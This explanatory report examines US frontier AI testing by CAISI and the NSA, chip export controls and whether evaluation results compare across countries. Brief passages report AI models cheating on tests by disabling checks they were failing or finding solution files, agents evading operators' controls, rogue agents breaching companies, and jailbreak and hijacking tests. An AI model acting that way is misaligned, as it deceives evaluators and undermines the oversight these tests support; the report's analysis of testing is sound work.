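# Exporting American AI Testing Standards, and What Chip Export Controls Contribute

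## What is the case for exporting American AI testing?

Several governments now test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to learn what they can do and how well their safeguards hold. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre inside the Commerce Department, does this testing, and the US government wants American methods to spread. One aim of *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is to spread American AI systems, computing hardware and standards throughout the world. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had told CAISI to help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards".

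The debate is about who decides how to measure the most capable models, and whether the method Washington chooses will apply elsewhere. American decisions already affect testing abroad. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. It dropped the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute is a British public body with its own testers, but its early access to American models depended partly on what the US government would allow.

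One argument for American leadership in AI testing links it to a separate policy, the export controls on AI chips. Supporters of this argument think the controls keep China behind and give Washington something to bargain with. Most opponents also want American standards used abroad, but think the controls make that harder.

### Tests, standards and regimes

An evaluation measures what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, much as a crash test measures the forces on a dummy when engineers drive a car into a barrier. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an evaluation in which CAISI gave overtly malicious requests to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using a common technique for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

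Those percentages mean little without a description of the requests, the trick and the rule for counting an answer as compliance. A technical standard can supply that description. A standard is an agreed written specification of how to measure, build or manage something, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For example, a sheet of A4 paper from one country fits a printer from another because both manufacturers use the same dimensions.

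Conformity assessment means checking that a product or process meets a standard. Either the maker or an outside body can do it, as when a laboratory tests a kettle before the manufacturer prints a safety mark on it. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results or certificates, which could let an AI developer go through one round of testing instead of one in every country.

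A regime is the set of rules on who must take a test and what follows from the result. In car safety, the crash is the test, the document that specifies the speed and the barrier is the standard, and the law that bars failing cars from sale is part of the regime. A country can import one of these without the others, for example by using American test methods but setting its own pass mark.

The distinction matters because the United States has so far developed more tests than rules. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date when it announced the framework. Developers do have some obligations. In October the president's AI task force said that they must report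 security incidents with their models, and several states have passed their own frontier-safety laws.

Export controls, a separate branch of policy, require government permission before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries, companies or uses. An American shop can sell night-vision goggles to a local hunter, but it may need permission to post the same pair abroad. That permission is called a licence, and it covers a particular case. A Chinese company can buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H200 the most advanced chip available to Chinese buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

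Controls of this kind have little effect on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. MacCarthy (2026) notes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Airbnb reportedly uses one, Alibaba's Qwen, for a customer service application. A government that can download a good model for free has less reason to bargain for an American one.

CAISI, known as the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, is also in the Commerce Department. The British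 government set up CAISI's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), after the first AI safety summit in 2023. Government testing bodies from several countries meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

### The argument in six claims

Different people have made different parts of the case. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, starts from testing. He wants a national standard with CAISI's evaluations near its centre, and he sees that standard as the base for a US-led global framework. Chip controls do not come into it. Anthropic starts from chips: controls preserve a lead, and with a secure lead "democracies set the rules and norms around AI". Its essay does not say that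 those norms would include American testing standards. Both companies compete with Chinese developers, so neither is a disinterested party. Joined together and spelled out, the argument comes to six claims:

1. The United States has tests that other governments would want.
2. Those tests give comparable results across countries.
3. Other governments will adopt the tests or recognise their results.
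4. Export controls on chips preserve an American lead in AI.
5. Washington can trade access to American technology for acceptance of its standards.
6. China will join, or it cannot offer other countries an attractive alternative.

The best argument for claim 1 is the access that American government testers have. Lehane argues that frontier AI raises national security questions that require resources, expertise and classified systems no American state can fully replicate. Many foreign governments can't fully replicate them either. Edwards reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the underlying system can do. There may also be demand abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that foreign buyers may hesitate over American AI if they have no impartial way to assess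 it.

Comparability (claim 2) would let one country rely on another's test results. If the same model passes in Washington and fails in Tokyo on nominally the same test, Japan has no reason to accept an American certificate. Access to the technology could encourage adoption (claim 3). Lehane quotes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a US-led forum that would set accepted standards and make the technology available to nations and companies that follow the rules.

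Claim 4 depends on the way the controls limit how many advanced chips reach China. Training the best models takes very large numbers of these chips, and American and allied firms make the best ones. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It adds that a chip shortage also slows the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and a crackdown on the copying of American models might let the United States and its allies lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It connects this lead to testing by arguing that companies feel more pressure to release models without first taking prudent safety measures when the race is close.

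*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) gives the fullest treatment of the trade in claim 5, drawing on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and academics. It describes three strategies for American AI exports. Under *control*, the best technology stays within a small club of allies. Under *diffusion*, American firms sell it as widely and as fast as they can. Under *leverage*, Washington sells it on conditions, which could include a promise to report AI incidents or to set up a national AI safety institute that works with the existing ones. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 is a partial precedent. It gave other governments incentives to adopt American technology standards in exchange for chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. The Trump administration repealed the rule that May.

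Claim 6 brings in China by either of two routes. One is that China might cooperate. Bessent said in November 2026 that a new dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants AI companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards among themselves, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. He sees no conflict between this and the chip policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he sums up his plan as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

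Otherwise China might decline and have too little to offer anyone else. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, believes chip export controls have limited China's ability to export AI technology as well as to build it (CNAS 2025).

### What depends on the chip controls

Claims 1 and 2 do not depend on chip controls. If Washington lifted them all, CAISI's tests would be just as good and their results just as comparable. Other governments' adoption of the tests depends on both claims, since nobody takes up a test that is useless or that gives different results in each country, but it does not strictly need the controls. IFP's own proposal pursues adoption by other means. American exporters would bundle their products with "sovereign evaluations toolkits", hardware and software developed in consultation with CAISI that would let a foreign government test the models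 itself.

Without chip export controls, the United States might still keep its lead in AI through talent, capital and a stronger chip industry.

The United States can trade access to American technology for acceptance of its testing only if it keeps its lead, because few governments will make concessions for something they can get elsewhere at the same quality or a lower price. It also needs the power to refuse a sale, and here the argument conflates two kinds of control. Restrictions on sales to China may keep China behind, but they give Washington no direct leverage over Brazil or Indonesia. For that, it would need to require licences for chips bound for those countries too, or have something else to withhold, such as the models themselves or government loans.

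China might still be willing to join if the chip export controls ended, since a government may want warning of dangerous accidents whatever chips it can buy. The weakness of a Chinese alternative depends much more on the controls. That weakness also affects the bargaining, because a country with a good offer from Beijing can turn down Washington's terms.

### The rival view

Opponents of this argument hold that chip controls push countries away and speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. The analysts Matthew Mittelsteadt and Keegan McBride made an early version of this case in Just Security's *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race*, published while Joe Biden was president. They wrote that after the October 2022 controls, China put more money into making its own chips, smugglers moved restricted chips into the country, and Nvidia redesigned products to stay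 within the letter of the rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further, predicting that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling, but also because the policy treats AI as a matter of hardware and the technology has since changed.

Chip scarcity may also have led Chinese developers to do more with less. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, suggests that the export controls pushed China to build cheaper, open and self-sufficient technologies and then give them away. Its evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic there in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. MacCarthy reports a lower estimate, a little over a third, for business use on the same service.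 OpenRouter is only one of many channels, and neither figure separates the effect of the controls from other reasons for Chinese models' popularity.

Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticizes the American plan for treating the rest of the world as a market and offering allies little in return. Many governments would rather not choose between the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing technology supply chains, in June 2026. Three weeks later it became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, partly in the hope of a voice in setting AI standards, according to Associated Press' *As the U.S. and China Form AI Blocs, Countries Are Increasingly Torn* (2026). The State Department holds that a trusted partner in Pax Silica cannot also take a substantive part in a competing vision for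 "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The opposing view is that such ultimatums drive away countries whose acceptance Washington needs.

Opponents want open sales and open standards-setting. Mittelsteadt and McBride would rely on existing legal powers for dangerous applications, give NIST more resources to develop internationally accepted standards with partners, and adapt American systems to languages that developers have neglected. American standards would then spread because people already use American products and trust the science behind the tests. Winter-Levy observes that chip companies have an obvious interest in this conclusion, though he thinks the reasoning goes beyond commerce.

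In response to the argument that the controls encourage China to develop substitutes, Anthropic, which supports the controls, points out that Beijing launched its big chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls, and that Chinese AI developers are still short of chips. Bessent's account of the H200 partly supports each side. He said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own chips, but he thought they were probably many years behind.

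Some of the disagreement is about how fast AI will change the world. Winter-Levy found that people who favour control often expect sudden breakthroughs, so that even a short lead could justify losing a great deal of trade and goodwill. Those who favour diffusion tend to expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with the gains going to the countries that use it most widely. They cite Britain's controls on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which they say mainly shrank the market for British firms. Winter-Levy, writing in December 2024, expected that a stark demonstration of some new AI capability would strengthen the case for control. By September 2026, Amodei was describing progress as "drastically faster" since the summer, as AI increasingly helped to build its successors.

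## How does the US government test frontier AI models?

The argument for exporting American testing starts with the claim that the United States has tests other governments would want. The US government has two testing efforts. CAISI evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers and publishes some of its methods. Since June 2026, the White House has been setting up a classified process to measure how well models can hack. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, has the deciding role in that process.

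### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes it as a small unit responsible for creating standards for new models and testing them before release. The institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office but kept the institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

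The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also called for NIST and CAISI to add AI to the incident response procedures that companies and agencies already use. Raunak and Cihon (2026) took up that task at NIST in May 2026, in *AI Incident Management*. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents. The practices cover AI agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

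In autumn 2026 the centre took a third name, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Bills in Congress still call it CAISI. The duties NIST lists for the centre include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI's focus areas in a NIST presentation (2026) included a similar aim, shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI. So CAISI both measures American models and promotes them abroad. A foreign regulator could reasonably ask whether it would publish a bad result about an American model as readily as one about a Chinese model.

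### How an evaluation works

CAISI tests models under agreements with developers, because no federal law obliges them to hand over a model. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. Five of the leading American developers therefore take part, though Meta does not.

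The developer then gives CAISI access to the model, often before its public release, though CAISI can also test models afterward. Many of the versions CAISI receives have weaker safeguards or none, because a model that refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it, and anyone who stole the model would get that ability.

CAISI concentrates on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also checks Chinese and other foreign models for security weaknesses, hidden backdoors and signs of foreign influence.

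One published example is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished the assessment 22 days later. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two kinds of tests. Capability tests measure how many tasks the model can solve in hacking and other fields. Safeguard tests measure how many sensitive biological questions the model blocks, whether it will help to develop cyberattacks, and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its safeguards. They also cover hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

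CAISI combines the capability results into one score, on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and should solve about 91% of them, and one 800 points higher should solve about 99%. The scale lets CAISI compare models released months apart, with a margin of error around each score. Deciding how much capability is too much requires a separate judgement about risk.

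AI agents are harder to assess because they take many steps and can make mistakes on the way to a correct result. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. His example is an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is right, so they would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

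Some of the work requires secret information or specialists CAISI does not employ. The May agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. These evaluators also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across government that CAISI convenes. CAISI's brief is to lead unclassified evaluations, so it presumably relies heavily on these partners for classified ones.

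After testing, the company can use the findings to improve its product, and the government has a clearer view of what the models can do and how American developers compare with foreign ones. CAISI does not issue a certificate or a pass mark, and the developer may release the model whatever CAISI finds. Outsiders can't easily tell how often the findings change a product. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have shared its findings privately, but other governments can't judge findings that aren't published.

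### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the classified process. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access to new models, but the White House shelved it two weeks before the signing after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Both the draft and the final order ruled out oversight of that kind.

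*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

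They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model in development is likely to meet the threshold, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, which could be companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to repair their systems. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may come well before any public release. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

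The order doesn't mention CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part only as one of the departments the lead agencies must consult, through the director of NIST. The testing provisions deal only with cyber capabilities, not biological or chemical weapons, which CAISI covers.

There is a good case for giving this work to the NSA. It has its own hackers and knows about attacks that no public benchmark could include. Publishing a detailed test of offensive hacking could also help attackers, or let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. Even Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who wants CAISI to publish more, praises the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in a letter released in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

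The weaknesses are mostly in what the process covers and who checks it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the process will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers, and that the order provides no new funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the main problem is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory do the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision. This would separate the two roles and preserve secrecy, though it would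 take longer.

### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the announcement came a few weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House kept it secret and would not say who had seen it.

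The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News reported on it again. A month later the Federation of American Scientists was still relying on the June order, which has no public definition of a covered frontier model. No published version of the framework has come to light since, so the order remains the main public guide to it. The order specifies the subject (cyber capabilities), the maximum period of access (30 days) and the official who decides (the NSA's director). The benchmarks, the threshold and the starting date remain secret.

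Meanwhile, the administration has turned to letting companies police themselves. In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. Sanger finds the accord much like the pledges Biden obtained in 2023, except that the companies also promised to embed outside experts who can warn of dangers.

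The accord now has some deadlines, unlike the August framework. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CAISI's role is less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press article what role government testing plays if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators.

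### CAISI's money, leadership and authority

CAISI is small for the work it has. The United States has most of the leading AI developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer estimates about $15 million for 2026, which includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

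CAISI's best asset is its technical staff, whom Transformer describes as some of the strongest talent in Washington. Transformer names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as head of AI safety in mid-2026. CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the Commerce Department gave CyberScoop no details of why. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

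In June the administration also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

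The halt was not complete. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 appeared on 17 July, more than a month after the report, and NIST has since published guidance from the centre. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. However, GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model, and an exception for Chinese models would be awkward for anyone hoping to export the tests, because foreign buyers of American AI need to know about American models. In his letter, Budd argues that publishing has benefits within the US too. He thinks that open findings help researchers and developers, and that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek has helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

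CAISI's position within the government is weak too. Congress has not written its duties into law, and neither agencies nor companies have to act on its advice. Transformer reports that CAISI had only a peripheral role when Washington blocked two Anthropic models in June and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the White House to soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

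Government purchasing could give companies a reason to act on CAISI's test results without a new law, because a company that can ignore a test report may still care about losing a federal customer. According to a NIST notice, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support AI evaluations during procurement.

### What could another government copy?

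A foreign government could copy a fair amount of US guidance on general testing methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces CAISI's draft guidance on tests in which software gives a model fixed tasks and scores its answers. Another NIST publication advises evaluators to state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. In November 2026 CAISI asked for comments on a draft about uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using AI. Researchers typically measure uplift by giving the same task to people with and without the AI and comparing their performance. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

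NIST has also drafted a four-stage procedure to help organisations build their own evaluations, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains. A ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta could use it today, but two ministries that did so could end up with quite different tests, because the procedure is meant to fit each organisation's aims.

AI testers need to keep some questions secret, because developers can train models on any that become public. Exam boards similarly publish the syllabus and marking rules but withhold the questions until the day of the exam. NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation, a programme separate from CAISI's agreements, grades models on data that developers have not seen, according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) follows a similar pattern, with appendices on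 its evaluations and methodology.

The August framework keeps secret what the tests cover as well as the questions themselves. Another government can't adopt its threshold, check whether the threshold is sensible, or find out whether an American model fell above or below it. If the US shared its verdict on a model, a close intelligence ally might accept it on trust. Brazil and India seem much less likely to, especially when the agency giving the verdict also spies on foreign governments.

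A country that copied every NIST guideline would still have to persuade OpenAI or Google to give it access to unreleased models. Most of what the United States can offer other countries is therefore good general methods and the results of tests they cannot run themselves. The value of those results depends on how much the US government is willing to share.

### State laws and bills in Congress

Most binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a measure, SB 315. The California and New York laws do not require developers to give government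 testers a model before release. But their texts are public, so a foreign legislature could copy them far more easily than it could copy the August framework.

Many technology companies want one national rule to replace the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft lost most of its Democratic support because of that provision. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.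 On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Other proposals would put CAISI into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in June, would codify its current role, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill from the summer, co-written by Obernolte, before the new Congress meets on 3 January. That bill would establish CAISI within the Commerce Department and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That budget would make CAISI slightly larger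 than UK AISI is now.

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, goes furthest on testing. Before releasing a covered model, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

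None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. In January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier developers but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

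## Can a test give the same result in two countries?

For Japan or Kenya to rely on an American test result, their own testers would need to be able to repeat the test and get roughly the same answer. Even simple measurements can vary from place to place. Water boils at about 100°C in Tokyo but at about 94°C in Nairobi, which is nearly 1,800 metres above sea level. Both readings are correct, and the difference in altitude explains the gap. An AI model's score depends on many more conditions, and testers are still finding out which of them matter.

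### What a score depends on besides the model

Some of the best evidence comes from a 2025 exercise by the Network, the group of government testing bodies. Testers from Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office gave two open-source models the same hacking puzzles, then changed one setting at a time. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the choice of puzzles affected the success rate more than any other factor. Both models had much lower success rates on the 40 professional-level puzzles in Cybench than on the 79 puzzles in Intercode. An institute that uses Cybench and one that uses Intercode could therefore publish very different hacking scores for the same model.

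Most other settings mattered less than the testers had expected. Telling the models to reason more carefully had no significant effect. Neither did removing one of their tools, possibly because the two main ones (a command line and a way to run Python programs) do many of the same jobs. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one model, which did worse at high settings.

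The testers also doubled the computing budget, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and gained almost nothing. That finding probably no longer holds for newer models. In 2026 UK AISI tested some of them on a simulated company network. Its chart of their progress, reproduced by the technology news site The Decoder, runs to 100 million tokens, and the curves for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber climb steeply past 1 million. A standard that fixed the budget at a level that was ample in 2025 would make a 2026 model look much weaker than it is.

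The number of attempts can change a score even more. If a model solves a task on 20% of its tries, and each try is independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. One institute could correctly report 20% and another 89%, depending on whether they count the average try or the best of ten. Tasks that a model solves only some of the time are common. Seah and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each Intercode task, and found that one model had a mix of successes and failures on 57% of the tasks and the other on 49%.

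Grading can also affect the result. A program can check the answer to a sum, but testers often use a second AI model to judge open-ended answers, and a lenient judge gives higher scores. The Network (NAAIMES) advises in *Best Practice* (2026) that testers compare a sample of the judge's decisions with those of people.

Finally, two institutes may be testing different versions of a model under the same name. Developers often supply a checkpoint, a version saved at one point in training. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview got through UK AISI's simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, while an earlier one managed 3, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that gap could be luck, but the newer version also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had passed. Open-weight models have a similar problem, because the companies that host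 them may store the parameters less precisely or limit how much text the model can take in. NAAIMES therefore tells testers to record the model, the host, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

### How large a gap could be chance?

Two institutes that match all these conditions will still get somewhat different scores. Suppose each runs 200 independent tasks on the same model, and one finds a success rate of 60% and the other 55%. The usual 95% margin of error on a success rate *p* from *n* tasks is:

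1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Both institutes' scores have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If the institutes repeatedly drew new sets of 200 tasks, a range of 7 points either side of each score would contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

The margin of error on the difference between the scores is larger than the margin on either score, because both scores could be off. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, which is nearly 10 points. The observed gap is only 5 points, so the results do not conflict. They also don't show that the institutes agree, because the true gap could be anything from nearly 15 points in one direction to about 5 in the other.

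Detecting a real gap of 5 points takes many more tasks. Testers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The number of tasks each institute needs is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05²

The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The answer is about 1,500 tasks each, or more if many are near-copies, since twenty versions of one puzzle provide much less information than twenty different puzzles.

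The institutes need fewer tasks if they both run the same ones. Sharing tasks removes the error that may arise when one institute draws harder questions, and only the tasks on which their results differ provide information about the gap. If the model succeeds on 10% of the tasks only at the first institute and 5% only at the second, and the other 85% come out the same at both, about 470 shared tasks would be enough to detect the 5-point gap. The saving depends on how often the results match, and it would vanish if success at one institute did not help predict success on the same task at the other.

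People could easily read too much into small gaps between UK AISI's own scores. On its expert-level hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference that The Decoder notes is within the margin of error. About a month earlier, in April 2026, UK AISI had put Mythos Preview at 73% on expert tasks. The set of tasks or the settings may have changed. A foreign ministry that saw only these three percentages could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

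Running more tasks reduces chance error but doesn't correct for differences in method. If one institute allows ten attempts at each task and the other allows one, running 1,500 tasks will only give a more precise estimate of the gap between their results.

### Weak elicitation, and models that notice the test

A model may get a low score because it can't do the task or because the testers didn't find the prompts, tools and settings that bring out its real ability. Finding them is called capability elicitation. An institute with little time or money will tend to do less of it and so get lower scores. This matters most for dangerous abilities, where poor testing makes a model look safe. If American testers report that a model can carry out an attack and Japanese testers report that it can't, the American result is usually better evidence, provided the model didn't cheat.

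NAAIMES lists cases of models cheating by searching for the answers online, disabling checks they were failing, or finding solution files left in the test environment. Testers can also inflate a score by adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting aside a handful of questions for exploration, using 70% to 80% for tuning, and keeping 20% to 30% for the reported score.

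Following that advice makes small tests much less precise. An institute with 200 tasks would have only 40 to 60 left for the final score, and its margin of error at a 60% success rate would grow from 7 percentage points to 12 to 15. The Network allows a smaller share of tasks to be used for tuning when there are very many of them, but many collections are small, such as Cybench, which has 40 tasks.

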